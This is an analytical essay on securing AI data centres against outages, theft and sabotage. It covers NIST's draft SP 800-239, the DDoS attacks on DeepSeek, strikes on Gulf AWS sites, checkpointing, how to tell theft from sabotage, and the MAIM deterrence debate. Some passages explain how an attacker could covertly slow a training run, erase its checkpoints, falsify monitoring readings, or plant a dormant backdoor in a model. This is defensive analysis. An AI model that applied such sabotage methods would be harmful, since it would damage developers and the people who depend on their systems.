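*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for large simulations. It is the first draft of NIST publication SP 800-239 and was open for comment until 25 September.

Of the differences between AI data centres and supercomputers, chip density affects availability more than less precise arithmetic or a wider range of specialised chips. A training cluster packs in so many chips, and connects them so tightly, that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a weeks-long training run. An AI data centre may also serve the public through a gateway, which checks incoming requests and passes them to the right servers, so it is more exposed than a supercomputer with a limited group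 of users. Some developers train one model across several sites, so attackers can also target the long-distance links between them.

Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established standards for securing these buildings. They also warn that the clusters' size and speed make it hard to log activity and notice anomalies in time. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, but in a training cluster huge volumes of traffic move between the machines inside.

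The draft's biggest omission on availability is the building, power supply and cooling controls, which it deliberately leaves to a separate NIST project. It also doesn't estimate how likely each threat is or how long recovery would take. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but parts of the final version could end up in government contracts, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

### Where a data centre can fail

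| Point of failure | Effect on a service | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Users can't connect | Little, unless the run spans several sites or needs outside data |
| Job scheduling | New copies of the model don't start | The run waits, or loses its chips to other work |
| Storage | Servers can't load the weights after a restart | Chips wait for data, and the software can't save checkpoints |
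| Power | The site stops, though other sites may take over | The run stops and loses its work since the last checkpoint |
| Cooling and its controls | Chips slow down, then shut off | A few hot machines can slow the whole run |
| Shared cloud provider | Several companies' services fail together | The developer may lose the cluster and its backups at once |

Attackers can flood an AI service with junk traffic or send it questions that take unusually large amounts of computing power to answer. If an ordinary answer takes 500 fragments of text and the answer to a hostile question takes 50,000, 10,000 hostile questions use roughly as much computing power as a million ordinary ones. Hostile questions are harder to block than junk traffic because customers ask difficult questions too. A gateway can help by limiting the number of fragments each account can use.

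Each server in a data centre has a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the server remotely, even when its main software has failed. An intruder who took over many of these processors could switch off much of a cluster. Customers who share a data centre can also harm one another. Guo and Tomlinson mention tenants who overuse shared resources or deliberately strain the power supply and cooling.

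A wrong command to a data centre's cooling system can cause an outage. In October 2023, a contractor upgrading a data centre in Singapore sent a signal that closed valves in the cooling system. The building overheated, and customers of two banks couldn't complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions, according to Singapore's government. This was an accident, but it shows that an intruder in the control system could cause an outage without access to the servers.

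### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek announced late on 27 January 2025 that it was under large-scale malicious attack and would limit new registrations. It had just released its R1 model, and its app had become the most popular free app in Apple's store. Existing users could still log in, at least at first. The disruption lasted several days, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

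Two Chinese security companies recorded distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on DeepSeek, in which many machines sent it traffic at once. One of the companies, NSFOCUS, detected three waves between 25 and 27 January. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* describes how, when DeepSeek moved its website to a new address, the attackers followed within hours and also hit its chat system and the interface that other programs use.

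XLab, the other company, traced the attacks back to 3 or 4 January, before R1 came out. It reported in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) that the attackers began with methods that are easy to block and moved on to harder ones. On 30 January, two botnets (networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely) joined in. XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands that day as in the wave two days earlier.

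The attacks were probably real, since two companies recorded them separately. It is less clear how much of the disruption they caused, because DeepSeek was also getting a rush of genuine new users.

DeepSeek did not say who had attacked it. Chinese state media said that the attack had started in the United States, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025). That is weak evidence of who was responsible, because an attacking machine's address shows where the machine is, not who controls it. XLab believed that the attackers had hired the botnets, which are rented out to many customers. It later linked one of them, RapperBot, to an outage at the social network X, according to Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running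 RapperBot for paying customers. Even if he did, that wouldn't show who had paid for the attack on DeepSeek.

### Other outages, and the strikes in the Gulf

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, although it recorded more errors later. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected unnamed "compute partners". International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the coding tool Cursor also went down because it relied on Claude and Grok.

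ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within two hours, which looks suspicious, but none of their developers reported an attack. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that several big cloud and network companies hadn't reported major incidents at the time either. The developers may have shared a supplier whose failure never appeared on a public status page, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

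Confirmed cases of a state using a cyberattack to disrupt an AI service are hard to find. In August 2026 an Iran-backed group claimed a DDoS attack that disrupted Bluesky, a social network rather than an AI service, for about 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack*. The group also claimed an attack on GitHub, where many AI developers keep their code.

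Physical attacks have caused far greater losses. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. AWS confirmed this within days, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fires broke out, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

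AWS divides each region into zones, separate data centres that act as backups for one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. In April the loss of a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

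The AWS sites Iran struck in the Gulf were general cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be far larger and so easier to hit, as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* points out. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but the military had not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. DeepSeek's service was unreliable for days, whereas parts of the Gulf facilities were still offline after six months and some customers' data was permanently lost.

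### Telling an attack from an accident

Users notice an outage at once but can't see the cause. The operator can check whether traffic rose before the service failed, where that traffic came from, and whether an engineer had just changed a setting. Most outages aren't caused by attacks, so a recent change by the operator's own staff is usually the first thing to check.

A claim of responsibility is weak evidence of an attack, because hackers gain publicity by taking credit for outages they didn't cause. In September 2026 a group calling itself APT IRAN claimed to have disrupted AT&T's telephone service in Texas, but AT&T blamed an attempted cable theft, according to Tech Times UK's *Iran Hackers Claim They Crippled AT&T in Texas* (2026). *Millions Affected as ChatGPT Outage Goes Global After UAE Hit*, in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, similarly attributed failures of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok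 and Gemini to the Gulf strikes, but offered no evidence that those services depended on the damaged buildings.

Even a credible claim of responsibility can mislead people about which state, if any, is involved. In November 2023 OpenAI attributed ChatGPT outages to traffic that looked like a DDoS attack, and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Some security researchers had suspected the group was a front for Russia. In October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it, without alleging any Russian involvement.

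### Limiting the loss

A service can survive the loss of a site if its other sites have room for the extra work. With equal sites, the most it can safely use in normal times is:

share of capacity in use = (number of sites − number it can afford to lose) ÷ number of sites

A service with three sites can run at 67 per cent of capacity if it plans for the loss of one, but only 33 per cent if it plans for the loss of two, as happened in the UAE. AI capacity costs an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so an operator with three one-gigawatt sites would leave at least $50 billion of equipment idle to cover the loss of one. A cheaper plan is to use the spare chips for work that can wait and switch users to a smaller model in an emergency. An army would need to test beforehand whether the smaller model was good enough.

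For training, the main protection is the checkpoint. Saving one too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. The computer scientist John Young worked out a good compromise in 1974:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Meta's Llama 3 training run failed about every 186 minutes. If saving a checkpoint pauses the run for one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes. A crash then loses about 10 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart. If restarting takes 20 minutes, an attacker who crashed the run once a day for 100 days would delay it by about 50 hours. Meta said that it kept its run productive more than 90 per cent of the time despite the interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson describe newer methods that lose less work, because the remaining machines recalculate only the part of a step that the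 failed machine was working on.

An attacker who can erase the checkpoints does much more damage. An attack on day 60 could wipe out all 60 days of training unless the developer keeps a copy that nobody can delete from within the cluster. With a weekly copy, the developer loses at most a week of training, plus the time it takes to rebuild the machines. Keeping such a copy isn't difficult. To resume training exactly, the software needs the weights and some running averages, which in a common setup come to about 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. At one gigabyte a second, copying that takes about four hours.

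But every extra copy of the weights is another thing to steal, and RAND advises developers to keep their weights on as few systems as possible. A developer can encrypt the copy and store the key elsewhere, but the copy is useless if an attacker destroys the key.

Backups also need testing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database. GitLab then found that none of its five backup methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer happened to have copied the database six hours earlier. An AI developer can test its backups by restarting a training run from the stored copy on different machines and checking that the model's error follows the same course as in the original run.

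The distance between a customer's main systems and its backups also matters. After the first strikes, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers whose only backups were in another Bahrain zone had no protection if both zones failed.

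### Slowing a training run

Checkpoints don't help against an attacker who slows training without stopping it. If an attacker cut the speed of a 100-day run by 10 per cent, the developer would lose about 11 days, compared with about two from the daily crashes.

An attacker might need to slow only a few machines, because the chips in a large training run exchange results at every step and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Such delays also happen without an attacker. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), a study of training jobs at ByteDance, found that slow parts of the system delayed about four in ten jobs by at least 10 per cent. Engineers who saw a 10 per cent slowdown would therefore have little reason to suspect sabotage. None of the 14 threats and challenges in the NIST draft is specifically about deliberate slowdowns.

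The most useful record is the number of fragments each chip processes per second during training, which engineers can compare with the speed of the same code on earlier days. Some variation is normal. Meta's training speed changed by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because the midday heat slowed its chips. The time each machine takes for a step would show whether a few machines were slowing the rest. Temperatures, clock speeds and time spent waiting for storage or the network would help to show why. Engineers could also use a dated log of changes to code and settings to find who had altered something just before the slowdown.

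Engineers can also run a small, fixed test job at regular intervals. If the test job slows down along with the real run, they should check the machines. If only the real run slows down, the problem is more likely to be in its code or data.

Interference that has been present from the first day is harder to spot because the developer has no earlier speed to compare with. It can compare its speed with the chips' theoretical maximum, but Meta reached only 38 to 43 per cent of that with Llama 3. If new code reached 35 per cent, the cause might be sabotage or ordinary engineering mistakes.

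An intruder might also falsify the records. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 by changing their speeds while showing the operators normal readings. An AI developer can guard against this by taking some measurements outside the cluster's software, such as from the building's electricity meter. If the software shows the chips fully active while the meter shows lower power use than usual, something is wrong. The meter wouldn't reveal an intruder who kept the chips busy with useless calculations, but the run would still process fewer fragments than it should.

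## Inferring an intruder's purpose and choosing a response

The makers of Stuxnet had to learn how the Iranian plant's controls worked before they could damage its centrifuges. Anyone who caught them at that stage could have mistaken them for ordinary spies collecting technical details. An AI developer can face the same uncertainty. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account and maps the servers may be planning to copy the model, corrupt it, shut it down, or just monitor the work.

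In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan (2017) explains why states keep running into this problem. A government can build a missile at home and keep it there until it needs to use it. But to do serious, targeted damage by hacking, it usually has to get into the target's network well in advance, study the system, and sometimes test its code on a replica. So even a government that only wants the option of attacking in a future war has to break in during peacetime.

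States also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. The NSA once got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and identified the hackers' past victims and future targets. If the hackers had noticed the intrusion, they could not have told whether it was defensive or preparation for an attack, because the same access would have served both purposes. Buchanan points out that the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires.

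Officials who find an intruder tend to judge the danger by how much they trust the other state and how important the network is, but neither is strong evidence of what this intruder wants. Even a correct guess about the intruder's purpose may later become wrong. Modern War Institute's book review *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* notes that intentions can change overnight, and a spy with an administrator's login could become a saboteur as soon as the order came.

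### How American agencies read Volt Typhoon

Investigators can sometimes infer an intruder's purpose. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gives their reasons.

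The hackers' choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage. Some victims were small organisations that held few obvious secrets but provided critical services to larger ones or to important places. Once inside, the hackers explored the network and stole login details, but took little else. They came back to the same organisations for years to keep their logins current, and had been inside some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have reached another.

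No single clue is enough to establish an intruder's purpose. Spies may also stay hidden and collect passwords, and a telephone company holds plenty of information that would interest them. But intruders who spend years inside a water company's network without reading its files presumably have a purpose other than espionage. TSA (2024), the agency responsible for transport security, described a wider shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards preparing for disruption.

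China has publicly denied responsibility. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission. If the report is right, it supports the agencies' reading, since a warning about Taiwan fits planned disruption better than spying.

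### Why an AI developer is a harder case

The agencies could reason this way because a water company has little that a spy would want. An AI developer's systems are valuable to thieves and saboteurs alike, so most of the same clues tell an investigator much less:

| Clue | At a water company | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Suggests disruption, because there is little to steal | Fits either purpose |
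| No files leave the network | Suggests disruption | A thief may be waiting for a better model to finish training |
| Repeated theft of passwords | Suggests someone keeping access for a crisis | Both a thief and a saboteur need working logins |
| Movement towards power or cooling controls | Suggests disruption | Still suggests disruption, because a rival's engineers would learn little from them |

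Investigators therefore have to focus on steps that only one purpose requires. A thief doesn't need to reach the cooling system or the offline backups, and a saboteur has little reason to compress a model's weights and prepare them for sending. But an intruder may not take such a step until late in the operation, when defenders have less time to stop it.

### A worked inference

Investigators can combine a clue with what they believed beforehand by using Bayes' rule:

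new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the purpose is theft ÷ chance of the clue if the purpose is sabotage)

Suppose they start by assuming that an intruder in an AI laboratory is nine times likelier to be a thief than a saboteur. They then find that the intruder has gained the power to alter saved weights. A thief only needs to read the weights, so the investigators judge this clue five times likelier under sabotage:

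9/1 × 1/5 = 9/5

chance of theft = 9 ÷ (9 + 5) ≈ 64 per cent

Theft is still the likelier purpose, but the chance of sabotage has risen from 10 to 36 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the starting odds:

| Starting odds of theft to sabotage | Chance of theft after the clue | Chance of sabotage after the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 19 to 1 | 79% | 21% |
| 9 to 1 | 64% | 36% |
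| 5 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 17% | 83% |

Nobody has good data for the starting odds. No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights, and the few public cases of sabotage are mostly unlike this one. One competent investigator could reasonably start at 19 to 1 and another at 3 to 1, and after seeing the same clue they would disagree about which purpose is likelier.

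The factor of five is also a guess. On many systems an administrator's account can both read and change files, so a thief who wanted only to read the weights would also gain the power to alter them. If the clue were only twice as likely under sabotage, the chance of theft would be 82 per cent. The intruder's behaviour is better evidence of purpose than the account's permissions. For example, a thief wouldn't need to try out a small change to a saved file.

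Investigators also have to avoid counting the same clue twice. Suppose they find that the intruder can delete the backups too, and again judge this five times more likely if the purpose is sabotage. Multiplying the odds of theft by another fifth would bring its probability down to 26 per cent. But if one stolen login opened both systems, the power to delete backups adds almost nothing to what they already knew. The calculation also assumes that the intruder has only one purpose, though a state could copy a model and then damage the original.

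### Acting on the less likely purpose

A defender doesn't need to think sabotage the likelier purpose before guarding against it. A precaution is worth taking if:

chance of sabotage × harm prevented > cost of the precaution

At a probability of 36 per cent, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 2.8 times the harm it causes. For example, the developer might delay a model's release by two days to compare the weights with a signed copy from before the intrusion. Even with starting odds of 99 to 1, the check would be worth making if a corrupted release would do at least 21 times as much harm as the delay. The developer can limit outgoing data at the same time, so it can guard against both theft and sabotage.

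An intruder's likely purpose matters more when theft and sabotage call for opposite responses. Investigators often want to leave an intruder in place for a while to learn which accounts the intruder controls and where stolen data is going. If the intruder seems to be a thief and the developer can tightly restrict what leaves the network, a few days of watching may be worth the risk. A suspected saboteur could use those days to alter the weights or wipe the backups, so the developer would usually do better to shut the intruder out at once, even if that means learning less about who was responsible.

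The intruder's purpose also affects who needs a warning. A hospital that uses the model needs to know quickly if someone may have altered it. If someone has only copied it, the hospital can keep using it, but the government needs to work out what a rival could now do with the copy.

### What international law says about spying

Governments also have to decide how they may lawfully respond. Spying is a crime under most countries' own laws, but international law has no general ban on it in peacetime. The best-known guide is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding text that an international group of legal experts published in 2017. The experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, explains that most of them also thought that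 calling an otherwise unlawful act espionage doesn't excuse it, though a minority thought that it sometimes does.

Stealing commercial secrets is politically more sensitive. In 2015 the G20 countries said that no state should conduct or support online theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage, and the United States and China made a similar agreement. But according to CCDCOE, the prevailing legal view is that these promises have not created a binding general rule. The promises also depend on the thief's intention. A government that stole a language model could say it wanted the model for its army, even though its companies might use it too.

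### Damage, loss of function and poisoning

Operations that cause damage are more likely to be unlawful. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a state violates another's sovereignty if it remotely causes physical damage on that state's territory, for instance by making a data centre's cooling equipment destroy itself. Most would treat a loss of function in the same way, but some would count only losses that require repairing or replacing physical parts, while others would include those that require reinstalling software or data. The experts did not agree on operations with smaller effects, such as planting malware or temporarily flooding a service with traffic.

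States disagree even more widely. The British government said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised entry into French systems by a state could breach its sovereignty, and the African Union took a similar position in 2024. Germany said in 2021 that physical harm breaches sovereignty and that some losses of function can, but that minor effects don't.

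The US Defense Department's chief lawyer said in 2020 that states' practice was not consistent enough to show a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent. In 2021 the American government added that such operations could be unlawful in certain circumstances, even when they fall short of force or coercive interference. This position leaves room for American hackers to operate abroad, but it makes it harder for Washington to say that a rival broke the law by breaking into an American AI company's systems.

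Poisoning is hard to classify under these positions. If an intruder corrupts a model so badly that the developer has to restore it from a backup, experts who treat having to reinstall data as a loss of function would probably include this case. A dormant backdoor is harder to classify because the model still works as its owner expects. If someone later used the backdoor to crash a military drone, the operation would have caused physical damage, and its legal status might change years after the intrusion. Planting poisoned text on a public website involves no intrusion, so even a state that objects to every intrusion would need a different argument against it.

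The classification affects what the victim state may do. It can respond to an unfriendly but lawful act by expelling diplomats or imposing trade restrictions that it was free to impose anyway. If another state acted unlawfully, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to get that state to stop or make amends. The victim could therefore have more freedom to disrupt the servers of a state that had wrecked a training run than those of a state that had only copied a model, even if the copying did the victim more harm.

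### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

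1. States will see a rival's bid for dominant AI as a threat to their survival.
2. They can detect the bid.
3. They can sabotage it before it succeeds.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore hold back.

They argue that a bid would be threatening whether it went well or badly. If the rival kept control of a superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), it might build weapons that made other states' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. For example, a developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each worked 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

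As for detection, they think an undiscovered flaw in a phone or workplace messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the means of sabotage as a ladder that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may take it for an ordinary fault. But sabotage can't deter a state that never notices it, so the threat has to be well known even if particular operations are secret.

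Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that already exists, not calling for attacks. This is only partly convincing, because they also recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, which they hope would make missile strikes unnecessary. They also want states to agree on the order of the steps in the escalation ladder, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what those centres are doing.

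The approach proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues conflicts with much of the security advice given to AI developers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that it needs security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection against well-financed terrorist groups, but not against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force wants protection against those operations, and Congress told the NSA to help defend AI from hostile states.

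### Poor visibility

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't see one another's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because much of its progress came from better methods. A state might therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to do so.

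Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that their inspection proposals would reduce it. The first point is fair, but it doesn't support the premise that states can detect a bid for superintelligence. If they can't, the deterrent is weaker, whatever the reason.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore believe they would win.

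Better spying would let a state see more of what a rival is doing, but it would bring back Buchanan's problem. To watch a rival's laboratory and be ready to sabotage it, a state needs lasting access to the laboratory's network, and that access would also let the state steal the model. Arnold notes that little separates monitoring a rival from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A laboratory that discovered such an intruder could not reliably tell a stabilising inspection from a theft or the start of an attack.

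### Unclear red lines

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Critics say that MAIM has no clear red line, and David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts it would take months or years. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is only weak evidence that the threat worked, since a rival might have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

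A recursion may also have no clear starting point. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages have arguably begun, because AI agents already do an important part of the programming at AI companies. Fully automated research could follow through many small steps, none of which would look like grounds for an attack.

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated research would work. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For instance, a limit on the number of chips in a data centre would be fairly easy to check but would not cover a laboratory that made a breakthrough with fewer chips.

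### Escalation and the cost of being sabotaged

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may not give a determined state enough reason to stop. If it gives up its project, it loses the project, and if it carries on and a rival sabotages it, it loses much the same thing. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds, V the value of winning, and D whatever the state would lose beyond the project itself, including money wasted by carrying on. Compared with giving up, a state that cares only about the expected result will carry on if:

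(1 − q) × V > q × D

If D is zero, the state does better to carry on whenever it has any chance of success. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, D has to be at least a ninth of V to deter the state, which is a large amount if V is the value of world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. Other states could then take stronger measures. These would increase D, but only by bringing the states closer to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects become resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly warns that a gap of several months in AI abilities could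 lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for dominance, and argue that other states could regard it as an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. That would be a large change from present law, because the United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model isn't normally one.

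Erica Lonergan is more sceptical of the whole idea. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents it as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that either side could get far enough ahead to dominate, given that American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, because without the prospect of an overwhelming lead, a state would have much less reason to risk a war over a training run.

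### Dispersed computing and stolen copies

Sabotage is easiest when a project depends on one enormous data centre. Barnett and Scher think that AI projects are probably easy to see and sabotage while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Suppose a project could continue at any one of four sites, and an attack on each site had an 80 per cent chance of success. If the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the chance of stopping the project would be:

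0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may become less centralised, and suggest that AI inspectors could then check sites without revealing the sites' secrets. They admit this idea is speculative. Arnold objects that such tools don't yet exist, and that development is already spread over many laboratories, some with several sites.

Theft creates a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues rank stealing a model's weights alongside covert sabotage, but theft affects deterrence differently because it creates another copy of the model rather than setting a project back. If the thief keeps that copy on drives in an unknown place, an attack on the thief's data centres won't destroy it. A state could also copy a rival's model and then wreck the original, advancing its own work and delaying its rival's in the same operation. Rendall and colleagues report some analysts'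 more hopeful view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. States would then have less reason to fear a rival's lead, and so less reason to attack that rival.

A thief with a stolen copy of a model would still face some threat of sabotage. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needed its own set of fifteen H200 chips, running 10,000 AI researchers would take 150,000 chips. The thief could use fewer by running several researchers on each set at once, but would probably still need a large data centre, which a rival could find and attack. A team of hackers would need only a few dozen chips, which would be much easier to hide.

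## How much weight each threat deserves

A developer can't always give theft and sabotage equal attention. Its security staff may have to choose between limiting the data that leaves the building and checking the data that comes in, and the law doesn't settle that choice. In Section 6601, the U.S. Congress told the NSA to look for anything that would help a hostile state advance its own AI or compromise someone else's, but didn't say how much weight to give each.

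### What the Defense Department has to do

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), another part of the same act, goes a little further by requiring the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the department buys. Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of a system "being stolen or tampered with". The section therefore covers both threats but provides no method for comparing them.

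The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest rules must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Capability is a sensible way to estimate what a thief would gain, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm tampering could cause. A rival's engineers may have no interest in a simple program that identifies vehicles in drone footage, yet people could die if someone corrupts it.

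The secretary must also weigh the benefits of tighter security against how much it would slow AI development. Congress required a status update by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself, according to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The department's existing cybersecurity certification scheme took from the 2020 defence act until autumn 2025 to finalise, so contractors may wait years for the new framework. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published after the June date, argues that the framework's content matters more than the report to Congress.

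A newer bill also does not rank the threats. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. The Pentagon's largest AI suppliers would have to report theft, exfiltration, sabotage and manipulation, and would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The deadline would depend on an incident's severity, which the contractor would have to judge.

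### Developers' thresholds

Some developers call for stronger protection of a model's weights once the model can automate AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic then recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state hacking groups. It recommends about the same for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons.

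SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It does plan to run ambitious security research projects and keep central logs of all critical development work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had earlier promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Protecting a company's own lead has thus become a reason to accept weaker security than the company thinks is needed.

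It may also be hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as then defined, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a category for AI self-improvement. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in that category triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the next rating, "Critical". OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported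 that OpenAI was preparing another version by August.

These thresholds help a developer decide when to strengthen its protection against theft, but not whether an extra safeguard on the weights is worth more than an extra check on the training data.

### Counting in months of lead

Theft and sabotage can both shorten a lead. If one country is nine months ahead, a theft that brings its rival forward by two months leaves a lead of seven, and so does sabotage that sets the leader back by two. This allows a common measure:

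expected loss = (chance of success × months shifted × months the shift lasts) + expected direct harm

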